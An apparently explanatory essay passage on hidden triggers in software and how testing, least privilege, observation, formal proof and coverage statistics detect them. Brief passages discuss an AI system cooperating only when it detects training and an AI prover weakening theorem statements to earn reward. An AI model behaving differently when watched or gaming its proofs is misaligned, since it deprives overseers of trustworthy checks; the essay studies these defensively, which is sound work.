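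Galloro, Polino and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware*, analysed 45,375 samples from 2010 to 2019 and found a smaller rise, of 12 per cent. They looked for 92 techniques and the other study looked for 53, so the levels in the two are not directly comparable. They also found that the techniques in use changed considerably, as one would expect if malware authors move to a new clue when testers remove an old one.

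An environment check is weak evidence of malice, because clean programs read the same information. A program may count processors to divide up its work, or find the mouse pointer to place a menu beside it. Maffia and colleagues excluded four techniques from their figures for this reason. When they ran samples with and without the false answers for those four, about 92 per cent behaved the same way. Even without those four techniques, 8.4 per cent of clean programs triggered the profiler. If one program in a hundred were malicious and the 2020 rate for malware applied, fewer than 5 per cent of the programs with an environment check would be malware.

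### Hidden code keyed to its neighbours

Even an ordinary set of installed packages can act as a clue to whether a program is being tested. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes research by the security company Island on a campaign of eight packages published since September 2026 on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. As in mathmain, the harmful code was encrypted, but here the key came from another package that a developer's project would probably have loaded already.

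A scanner that ran one of these packages alone did not load the other, so the code stayed encrypted and the scanner observed nothing harmful. Reading the files one package at a time was not enough either, because the attacker had split the hidden code and the instructions for decrypting it between two packages from different accounts. To trigger the code, a scanner would have had to build something like a real project. Testing a new package beside each of 1,000 popular libraries takes 1,000 runs, and testing it beside every pair of them takes nearly half a million.

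### More realistic machines and real hardware

Testers can counter this by making the test machine look more like a real one. Maffia and colleagues put documents and spreadsheets on their test machines so that each resembled an office computer. Memory was harder to provide. They ran 150 virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on one server with 512 gigabytes of memory, and gave each machine 2 gigabytes. At 16 gigabytes each, the server would have had room for only 32 machines.

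Giving a program false answers about its machine takes fewer resources than adding real memory. The profiler, for example, reported four processors to programs running on one. But someone has to write each false answer in advance, so this method works only against clues testers already know. The profiler also made programs take more than twice as long on average, a delay that programs can detect unless the tester also falsifies the clock.

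Running the program on a physical computer removes every clue that comes from simulating the hardware, but it costs more and gives the tester fewer ways to observe the program from outside. The machine may still have no human user and no normal network, and the test still ends after a few minutes.

Sometimes ordinary use changes until it resembles the test. Companies now run much of their own work on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them gives up valuable targets. Maffia and colleagues suggest that this is why checks for virtual machines have become less common.

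Testing a car on a real road is the equivalent of running a program on real hardware. Europe began to phase in road testing of new models in 2017. The ICCT reviewed tests of diesel cars built before that change and found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages, though it set the threshold itself, using assumptions about how a properly controlled engine behaves. Road tests are harder to compare with one another because traffic, weather and drivers vary. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) describes how engineers addressed this by driving a car on a road and then closely reproducing the route on a dynamometer. If the readings still differ, the route is less likely to be the cause.

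Testers can also make laboratory tests less predictable. Soon after sending Volkswagen its notice of violation, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes in emission control by testing the vehicle, without access to its code. Varying the tests works against software that checks for a fixed test profile, but it would not help against a long timer unless some of the tests also lasted longer.

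### Controlled clocks, random numbers and networks

Instead of imitating the real environment, a tester can take control of what the program reads from it. Suppose a library charges 25 cents for each day a book is overdue, up to ten dollars. Its software contains this function, which returns the fee in cents:

```
def late_fee(due):
    today = date.today()
    days = (today - due).days
    if days <= 0:
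        return 0
    if today == date(2029, 5, 17):
        return 0
    return min(25 * days, 1000)
```

The function charges no late fee on 17 May 2029, and until then no choice of due date will reveal this. The fix is to delete the second line, which reads the machine's clock, and change the first to `def late_fee(due, today):`, so that the caller supplies the date. Programmers call this injecting the clock. It moves the date from the environment e into the declared input x, so a tester can check the fee for any day without waiting for that day to arrive.

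For a book due on 1 May 2029 and returned on 17 May, the fee should be 400 cents, but the function returns 0. One test with the injected clock set to that return date is enough to expose the trigger. A careful tester would probably try the end of a month, New Year's Day and 29 February, but would have no obvious reason to try 17 May 2029, an ordinary Thursday.

For this function, the tester could try every day from 2027 to 2056. A computer can get through those 10,958 days almost at once, and the rule for the fee supplies the right answer each time. This stops being practical when the condition is narrower. A trigger set to one particular second in those thirty years would leave about 947 million seconds to try, and one that required both a particular day and a particular due date would leave about 120 million pairs of dates. Whole applications also take far longer to run than this function,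 and often have no simple rule that gives the right answer for every date.

The method also requires control of every way the program can get the time. Code that receives an injected date can still read the real one from the operating system, or infer it from a recently changed file or a network reply. Any mismatch is a clue that the program is being tested. But a consistent false clock can be very effective. Maffia and colleagues gave their samples a virtual clock that hid the delay caused by monitoring. When they switched it off for samples that used a common timing check, only 6 per cent behaved as before.

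A tester can also control random numbers. If the tester supplies and records the random draws in Pandya's database packages, the crash recurs at the same query each time those draws are replayed, and an engineer can trace it like any other fault. A tester can likewise replace the network with recorded replies, but these contain only what the server sent at the time, and an attacker who controls the server can send something different after the tests end.

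### Withholding what the program does not need

The late-fee function needs only the number of days overdue, not the date. If that number is its only argument and it can read nothing else, it cannot single out 17 May 2029. Withholding the reference number would likewise have removed the trigger from the payment company's fee calculator. Under the principle that security engineers call least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires.

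Some other part of the library's software must still read the clock to count the days, and a dishonest programmer could put the trigger there. But reviewers looking for a date trigger have less code to read.

Least privilege is less useful when the program needs the clue to do its work. An engine controller has to read speed, temperature and air pressure to run the engine, and from speed alone it can calculate the distance that Volkswagen's curves required. There is less reason to give it the steering angle. On an ordinary computer, hiding the processor count or the pointer position would break many legitimate programs, though the system could give every program the same standard answer where an exact one is unnecessary.

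### Observation in ordinary use

Recognising a test helps a program hide misbehaviour only if some of its use goes unmonitored. If every car had carried an exhaust NOx sensor that reported to someone other than the manufacturer, the curves Volkswagen's software used to recognise emissions tests would not have hidden the cars' emissions on the road.

Continued observation reveals the payload only after it has run, so it is best suited to harm that is gradual or reversible. Excess NOx from one car on one day does little damage, and a regulator who notices within a month can prevent most of the total harm. Observation would have helped much less against Lu's kill switch, which did its damage at once. The observer also needs a way to tell whether the program's output is correct on live data, where nobody has written down the expected answers.

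Software registries use a version of this approach, in which some users benefit from what others find. SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026) reports that Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside packages in a project, now waits three days by default before adopting a new release. During that time a security company or an earlier user may find a problem and have the release withdrawn. The delay protects against payloads that run, or that someone finds by inspection, within three days of publication, but the sabotaged NuGet packages went unreported for far longer.

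## What Rice's theorem rules out, and what proof still allows

No tool can reliably determine, for every program, whether the code contains a payload. Such a tool would make it unnecessary to wait for a payload to run in ordinary use. The limit follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

Rice's theorem is about semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does when it runs. Two programs that behave identically on every input therefore have the same semantic properties. "Never charges a fee of zero" is a semantic property of a fee calculator. "Contains the number 2718281828" is a syntactic property, because it depends on the text of the code, and a text search can check for it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable,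 which means that no algorithm can take any program and always finish with the correct answer about whether the program has the property.

In Rice's theorem, the input can include the environment e, and the behaviour can include every file the program writes and every connection it opens. The theorem therefore also covers payloads like the one in mathmain, which left the returned answer unchanged.

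### A perfect detector would solve the halting problem

Rice's proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops when it runs on that input. Suppose such an algorithm existed. We could use it to write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses the algorithm to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. If the prediction is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. Given its own text, D stops exactly when the algorithm predicts that it won't, so the algorithm is wrong about D.

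Now suppose a company sells a perfect detector of free transfers, which reports whether a fee calculator can ever return zero. Take any P and x, and write this calculator:

```
def q(amount, reference):
    simulate(P, x)
    return 0
```

The first line runs P inside an interpreter, so nothing P does can count as charging a fee. q returns zero every time if P stops on x, and never returns if P runs forever. The detector's output on q would therefore determine whether P stops on x. No algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the detector cannot exist.

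The same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property. Assume that a program which never stops lacks the property, and pick some program B that has it. A program that simulates P on x and then behaves like B has the property exactly when P stops. (If a program that never stops does have the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead.)

A calculator that hangs would fail its first test, so this example may seem to have little to do with hidden triggers. But a small change produces a calculator that always answers:

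```
def q2(amount, reference):
    if halts_within(P, x, reference):
        return 0
    return correct_fee(amount)
```

Here the reference number can be any whole number, and the second line simulates only that many steps of P. If P never stops on x, q2 charges the right fee for every transfer. If P stops after a billion steps, q2 charges nothing whenever the reference number is a billion or more, and every test with a smaller number passes. A tool that could always distinguish a correct calculator from one with a trigger would again solve the halting problem.

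### Searching can confirm a trigger but not its absence

If a payload can be observed in a finite run, a systematic search will eventually find it. In round k, the searcher runs the program on the first k inputs for k steps each. As k grows, the search covers every input for any given number of steps, so if q2 has a trigger, some round will reach it.

If q2 has no trigger, the search goes on forever, and the searcher can never tell from the search alone whether a trigger has yet to be found or doesn't exist. No method can confirm the absence of a trigger in every program that lacks one. If one algorithm could always confirm a trigger's presence and another its absence, we could run both at once and wait for one to answer. That would decide the question for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out.

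An algorithm can confirm a semantic property if it eventually answers yes for every program that has the property and never answers yes for one that lacks it, though it may run forever on those that lack it. By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a generalisation of Rice's, this is possible only if a program has the property exactly when some finite part of its input-output behaviour has it. "Returns zero for some input" meets this condition, because one input with its result is enough.

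"Never returns zero" does not meet that condition. A program that never answers has this property, because its input-output behaviour is empty and so contains no zeros. But the empty behaviour is also a finite part of every other program's behaviour. If an algorithm could confirm the property, every program would have to have it, including the sabotaged fee calculator. "Returns the right fee for every input" also fails, because no finite set of results covers infinitely many inputs.

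Searching cannot confirm some kinds of misbehaviour either. If the payload makes a program hang, an observer cannot in general tell whether the program has hung forever or is just slow.

### Three misreadings of the theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that decides, for every program, whether it is safe. It does not follow, as people sometimes conclude, that nobody can know whether a particular program is safe. For example, anyone who reads the fee calculator can see that it is right for every reference number except 2718281828.

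The theorem still allows useful automatic tools. A tool can be right every time it accepts a program if it rejects some harmless programs or gives no answer for them. For example, a checker could accept only calculators that never read the reference number. It would never accept a calculator with a trigger on that number, but it would reject a harmless one that wrote the number to a log. Other tools report only triggers they have found and can miss others. The theorem rules out only a tool that always finishes and never makes either kind of error.

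Finally, the theorem assumes programs with unlimited memory, but real machines have a fixed amount. If a machine receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it stops by running it until it either stops or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so this works only in principle.

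On a finite machine, the practical obstacle to finding a trigger is computing time. Suppose we turn a program with a fixed number of input bits into a circuit, turn its specification into another, and add a part that outputs 1 whenever the two disagree. Finding a trigger then means finding input bits that make the combined circuit output 1, which is the satisfiability problem. Conversely, given any logical formula, we can write a fee calculator that charges zero when the input bits make the formula true, and this calculator has a trigger exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that quickly found triggers in every circuit would therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem, and no known method does.

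With 32 bits each for the amount and the reference number, the fee calculator has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years, while a solver that analyses the comparison in the code can find the trigger in a moment. But recovering a trigger from code can be as hard as inverting a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which no known method can efficiently reverse.

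### What obfuscation can and cannot hide

If an attacker could scramble code so thoroughly that reading it revealed no more than running it, reviewers would have no advantage over testers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, studied whether this is possible. An ideal obfuscator would turn any program into a "virtual black box". The new program would compute the same function, and anything a reader could efficiently work out from its code, they could also work out by running it.

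The paper proves that no obfuscator can do this for all programs. One argument uses a program C that returns a secret value, β, when given a secret input, α, and returns 0 for every other input. A second program, D, takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run C and D has almost no chance of guessing α, so they cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0. But someone who has C's code can pass it to D, which returns 1 however thoroughly the code has been scrambled. Barak and colleagues then combine C and D into a single program.

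C is a trigger-conditioned program, so in this example having the code reveals something that running it would not. That is little help to a reviewer, though, because an ordinary attacker would not supply a program like D with the secrets built in. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived and note that their result leaves weaker forms of obfuscation possible. One of these, indistinguishability obfuscation, scrambles two circuits of the same size and behaviour so that nobody can efficiently tell which was which. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions about how hard certain problems are.

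### A game between attacker and defender

Indistinguishability obfuscation is one of the tools that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, use to ask when backdoors can be detected at all. They define a game about functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an honest function f from some class of functions.
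2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, and the probability that it differs from f on a random input must be at most ε.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description and has to say which pair it is.

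The defender only has to judge one given input, which is easier than finding a trigger in a program. Christiano and colleagues chose this version because Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir had shown in 2022 that backdoors can be undetectable when the defender has no input to judge.

The trigger's randomness matters. Consider functions that return 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. If the attacker could choose the trigger x* before choosing f, they could let f return 1 only at x* and let f* return 1 only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

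With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the richness of the class, measured by its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of zeros and ones. The defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. To do so, the defender takes random samples of the function received, uses them to predict its value at the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. Since f and f* rarely differ, most samples contain no trace of the backdoor, and the vote gives the value without the backdoor. If the actual output differs from the vote, the input is the trigger. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender's chance of winning by this method is at least about 98.5 per cent.

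Narrow triggers are harder to hit in testing but easier to recognise in this game, because a function from a limited class that departs from its usual pattern at only a few inputs must be an unusual member of that class.

This general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with realistic limits on computing time can still win for any class of functions that an algorithm can efficiently learn from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits, which can represent practically any efficient computation on inputs of fixed length. In the proof, the backdoored circuit differs from the one without a backdoor at a single input.

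Decision trees are an encouraging case. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf reached after k tests receives one in 2ᵏ uniformly random inputs. If f and f* give different answers at the trigger, they also differ on every input that matches the trigger on the bits either tree tested. If they differ only rarely, the trees must have tested many bits, so at least one of the two paths is long. A random input seldom follows a long path in a tree of moderate size. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that it goes through more than 30 tests is below one in two million. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long.

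These theorems don't show how hard it is to find a backdoor in an actual product. The negative result depends on a circuit that the attacker built with special cryptographic tools, and most sabotaged code is far less well hidden. The positive results depend on a random trigger, but Davis Lu chose his own account and Yung-Hsun Lin chose his own birthday. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the application that interests them most, an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it detects signs of training, since nothing makes such a system's trigger random.

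They also note that the defender could easily detect the trigger in their hard circuit if given the secret key that the attacker used to build it. The difficulty comes from receiving the finished program without any record of how its author made it, and a customer can change that by asking the author for more than the program itself.

### Asking the author for a proof

The customer can require a formal proof that the program meets its specification, written so that a machine can check every step. Finding such a proof may take years, but checking it is routine. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the checker accepts programs that come with a valid proof and rejects all others, including correct ones whose authors found no proof.

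Some correct programs have no proof of correctness in a given proof system. If every correct program had one, an algorithm could search through all possible proofs and eventually confirm any correct program. The Rice–Shapiro theorem rules out such an algorithm.

For the fee calculator, the author would have to prove that for every amount a and every reference number r,

fee_for(a, r) = min(5000, max(50, ⌊2a/100⌋)).

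When r is 2718281828, the left side is 0 and the right side is at least 50. The statement is therefore false, so if the proof system is sound, the statement has no valid proof and the checker will reject whatever the author submits. This holds however narrow or well disguised the trigger is, and nobody has to find it. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of the proof system Lean, makes the same contrast between testing, which gives confidence that is hard to quantify, and a proof, which covers every possible input.

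### What the seL4 proofs cover and assume

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers completed a proof in 2009 that its C code does what the specification requires. The seL4 project describes this as behaving precisely as specified "and nothing more", which is the condition that the Waterloo slides advise programmers to read into every specification. On some types of processor, further proofs extend the result to the compiled machine code, and show that one program cannot change another's data without permission.

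The project reports no functional defects in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than fifteen years of tests and use, but over the same period it found small defects in every category of unverified code in the kernel. The comparison is informative because the same project wrote both. The project also cites a study of C compilers that spent six years of processor time looking for wrong output from CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. The study found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, but none of these in CompCert.

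seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take for granted. They assume that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code are right on ARM processors, that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the correct initial state, and that the hardware works as the model describes. They also assume that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The original report, *seL4*, had to assume a correct compiler as well, but the later machine-code proofs removed that assumption on the processors they cover.

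Every theorem about seL4 would hold even if the start-up code contained a trigger, because the theorems apply only once the kernel has started properly. The proof still helps a reviewer look for such a trigger, since the 1,200 lines of start-up code are much easier to read closely than the whole kernel.

The proof that secrets do not leak also does not cover timing, so a program may still be able to infer another program's secrets from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes work to extend the seL4 proofs to cover timing, and cites earlier measurements showing that on some processors the kernel could not close all such timing channels.

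### Verified software written by AI

The main objection to proof used to be that it took so much expert work. In 2026 AI systems greatly reduced that work. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.

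Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 existing open-source libraries. Claude turned the libraries' fuzz tests into formal specifications and proved that the programs would not crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

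These results show that proof is now possible for ordinary software that nobody designed with proof in mind. They are more limited as evidence against logic bombs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states that they cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor running Linux. The sabotaged fee calculator would satisfy a no-crash theorem, because it returns zero without crashing. A library whose payload runs only when given a file larger than 64 megabytes would also satisfy one.

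In a test of another AI-written program, the bugs found were in code that the proof did not cover. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an AI agent ran lean-zip on more than 105 million generated inputs in April 2026. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a way to crash the program through the part that reads archive files, which had no theorems, and a memory error in the runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on.

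The theorem about compressing and decompressing would also be true of two functions that returned their input unchanged. Other lean-zip theorems cover the compression format, but the example shows why a reader has to check what a theorem states before relying on the word "verified". In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On a standard set of programming problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Of those it accepted, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition, the part of a Dafny program that states what its result must satisfy. Only 1.9 per cent had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification.

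The verifier had made no mistake, since it had checked every condition written in the programs. A program without a postcondition may also still be correct. But even with Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which requires a link to the specification, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of the verified programs in two sets of problems failed hidden tests. The most likely explanation is that many of those specifications did not fully express the problem's requirements.

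The proof checker is also a program and can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents had found flaws in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Under close human supervision, Claude then wrote a new kernel and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. The compiler and runtime underneath could still be faulty, so the Lean developers also supply a version in another programming language and encourage users to check each proof with several kernels. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) recommends running certain tests on AI-generated Lean code before trusting the claim that Lean has checked it.

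### How a trigger can survive a valid proof

A specification can be too weak to exclude the payload. Suppose the payment company asks only for a proof that the fee never exceeds 50 dollars. The sabotaged calculator meets this requirement for every input, because a fee of zero is under the limit, and a correct proof checker will accept the proof.

A theorem's conditions can also leave out the trigger. If the theorem applies only to reference numbers below two billion, the calculator passes again, because 2718281828 is larger. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example whose condition excludes every case. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system's formal version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem applied to nothing and the false claim became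 provable. An AI system rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken statements in this way, whether or not anyone intends to hide something.

The environment e causes a different difficulty, because a proof covers only what its model includes. The library's late-fee function reads the clock and charges nothing on 17 May 2029. If the model lets the clock return any date, the proof fails because the fee is wrong on that day. If the model gives the clock one fixed date, the proof can succeed with the trigger still in place. Injecting the clock prevents this, because the theorem then has to hold for every date.

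The model may also fail to match the program. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, cite a benchmark in which AI systems wrote formal models of existing software. The models scored close to 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the program into a model mechanically and, where nobody has proved the translator correct, using differential testing to compare the two.

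The seL4 developers, who have one of the most complete proofs of any operating system kernel, still run hundreds of tests for every change to the code. They test the hardware interfaces that the proof assumes are correct and the configurations it does not cover. They also test verified code, to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

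## What a clean test run and a coverage figure show

Most software has no formal proof of correctness, so the people who depend on it rely on tests. If the tests use random inputs and none fails, testers can use basic probability to estimate an upper limit on how often the program will fail on inputs of the same kind.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Let p be the probability that one random test satisfies the trigger. If a tester draws n tests independently from the same distribution, the probability that all of them miss the trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, where np is the expected number of tests that satisfy the trigger.

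The sabotaged fee calculator goes wrong at one of 2³² reference numbers, so a test with a uniformly random reference number hits the trigger with probability p = 2⁻³², or about 0.23 in a billion. For a billion tests, np is 0.233 and the chance that every test misses is about 79 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger takes nearly 13 billion tests, three times the number of possible reference numbers, because random draws repeat some numbers and skip others. At a million tests a second, those random tests would take about three and a half hours, while trying every number in order would take 72 minutes and be certain to hit the trigger.

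With a 64-bit reference number, a billion random tests would have about one chance in 18 billion of hitting the trigger. Each extra bit in the trigger doubles the tester's work and adds almost none for the author.

### The 3/n bound

The tester does not know p, but if n random tests have all passed, we can find the largest p that would still give a clean run 5 per cent of the time by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After a thousand clean tests, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on at most 0.3 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way.

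The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty runs of n tests would come out clean. It does not mean that the program has a 95 per cent chance of being free of bugs. After a billion clean tests, the bound is 3 in a billion. The sabotaged calculator's failure rate is about thirteen times lower than that, so the bound would be correct with the bomb still in place.

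The bound also holds only if the oracle detects every failure and the tests are chosen at random. It does not apply to the ten fee calculations in the earlier table, because the tester picked those by hand.

### Estimating what the tests have yet to reach

The 3/n bound uses only the fact that nothing failed. A tester who also records which code each test executes can estimate how much of the program's behaviour is still unseen. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define three quantities for this:

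- The residual risk r is the probability that the next test reveals a bug not yet seen.
- The discovery probability m is the probability that the next test does anything new, which means executing some piece of code for the first time or revealing a new bug.
- The coverage rate U is the average number of new things the next test would add.

A test that reveals a new bug does something new, so r ≤ m. Each test that does something new adds at least one to the count being averaged, so m ≤ U.

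The usual estimate of U is the number of code elements that exactly one test has executed, divided by n. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised this estimate, known as Good–Turing, while breaking German naval codes, to judge how likely the next message was to use a three-letter group they had not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks it on a simplified simulation of 2,000 messages. Exactly 802 groups appeared only once, which gives an estimate of 40.1 per cent. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2 per cent used a new group.

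This works because each test adds to the others exactly those elements that no other test executed. Averaging the number of these elements over all n tests gives the number of elements executed by only one test, divided by n.

Suppose a tester gives a payment program 200 random inputs, and five blocks of code run exactly once. Four handle refunds and ran together in one test, while the fifth formats a foreign address and ran in another. The Good–Turing estimate of m is 5/200, or 2.5 per cent. But only two of the 200 tests ran any of the five blocks, so a better estimate is 2/200, or 1 per cent. Lee and Böhme use this second method, which they adapted from work by the statisticians Ma and Chao. They call it dependency-aware because it allows for blocks that tend to run together.

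The difference can be much larger. In an imaginary program that Lee and Böhme describe, the hundredth test is the first to enter a rarely used part about a thousand blocks long. That test raises the Good–Turing estimate from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability, while their estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the Good–Turing estimate to a test of the image library libjpeg-turbo. After twelve hours, the fuzzer AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths through the code had run exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was 0.8 in a million, so finding another new path would take about 1.3 million more inputs. AFL's own display was less helpful because it made the search seem to be speeding up. The latest new path had appeared 18 minutes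 before the first reading and 31 seconds before the second.

For crashes alone, 3/n would give a tighter limit of 0.024 in a million after 24 hours. The discovery estimate is more useful for deciding whether further testing is likely to reach untested code. Strictly, both calculations assume that every input comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of AFL's inputs.

### When the fuzzer changes its own inputs

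AFL is coverage-guided, so its distribution of inputs shifts during the run, and the chance of finding a particular bug can rise. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and found that estimators designed for a fixed distribution substantially underestimate the true risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need a run orders of magnitude longer.

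Lee and Böhme first tested their estimator without this complication, on a fuzzer they had altered to draw inputs from a fixed distribution. They ran it twenty times on each of eight widely used programs and measured how often later inputs actually reached new code. Their estimator's average error ranged from 2 per cent of Good–Turing's error, for the database SQLite, to 95 per cent, for the image library libpng, with a median of about 20 per cent.

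They also asked when a tester would stop if the rule was to keep testing until m fell below a chosen threshold. The table gives average times in minutes for one threshold per program.

| Program | Threshold for m | m actually reached it | Good–Turing estimate reached it | Lee and Böhme's estimate reached it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SQLite | 10⁻³ | 6.4 | 355.9 | 7.2 |
| FreeType | 10⁻³ | 9.8 | 26.8 | 10.7 |
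| libxml2 | 10⁻³ | 59.2 | 111.0 | 57.3 |
| libjpeg | 10⁻⁵ | 42.3 | 160.7 | 51.0 |
| zlib | 10⁻⁶ | 65.9 | 118.6 | 73.6 |
| JsonCpp | 10⁻⁶ | 21.1 | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| libpng | 10⁻⁶ | 63.7 | 95.7 | 87.0 |
| libpcap | 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 | 780.7 | 567.2 |

Both methods failed badly on libpcap because the fuzzer found too little new code to estimate from. For the other seven programs, the median error in stopping time across all thresholds was 17 per cent with the new estimator and 127 per cent with Good–Turing.

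Neither method estimates the risk of a bug accurately, because most newly reached code contains no bugs. On four programs with known crashes, the average error was 38 to 348 times the true residual risk for the new estimator and 124 to 3,557 times for Good–Turing.

The estimates were much less accurate for fuzzers that adapt their inputs. One of the 2021 estimators underestimated the discovery probability on all eight programs, typically by a factor of about 2,600. Another overestimated it by a factor of about 70, and Lee and Böhme's modified version of that estimator overestimated it by a factor of about 33. An underestimate can lead a tester to stop while the risk is still high, whereas an overestimate wastes computer time.

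These estimates can also fail on a narrow trigger when the distribution is fixed. Suppose a tester gives the fee calculator a billion transfers with random 32-bit amounts and reference numbers. Even the rarest legitimate statement, which raises a fee to the minimum, runs about 580 times. If no test hits the trigger, no statement has run exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. Lee and Böhme avoid a zero by counting one such statement anyway, which gives an estimate of 1/n.

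### Why the bound does not protect against someone who knows the trigger

All these figures apply only to inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Böhme points out that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer can never generate a certain input, a clean run of any length is no evidence about that input.

Let P(τ) be the probability that one of the tester's draws satisfies the trigger, and Q(τ) the same probability in actual use of the program. The 3/n bound limits P(τ). If δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, then Q(τ) ≤ P(τ) + δ. If the tests replay a fair sample of last month's transfers, and next month's transfers are similar, δ is small and the bound roughly holds for real use.

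If the person who planted 2718281828 in the calculator uses that number for every transfer, the calculator fails every time and Q(τ) is 1. Random transfers trigger the failure only about once in 4.3 billion, so P(τ) is close to zero. δ must therefore be close to 1, and the inequality excludes nothing.

The bound is just as weak for an environment the tests never sampled. Suppose a tester gives the library's late-fee function a billion random due dates in one afternoon, and every fee is right. Then n is a billion for due dates but only 1 for the current date, because every test read the same day from the clock. Even if that day had been chosen at random, solving (1 − p)¹ = 0.05 gives p = 0.95, so these tests cannot exclude a function that fails on 95 per cent of days.

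A tester who controls the clock can draw the current date at random too. A thousand clean tests on random dates between 2027 and 2056 would put an upper limit on failures of about 0.3 per cent of days, or 33 of the 10,958, but the function fails on only one day. The tester also has to think of varying the date, and nobody at Davis Lu's company would have thought of drawing the state of his account at random.

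### Four kinds of coverage

Tests that never meet a trigger condition can still help a reviewer find it, if the tester records which code the tests executed. The table shows four ways of measuring this, with the results for the ten tests of the fee calculator.

| Kind of coverage | What full coverage requires | Total in the calculator | Reached by the ten tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Statement | Every statement runs | 8 | 7 |
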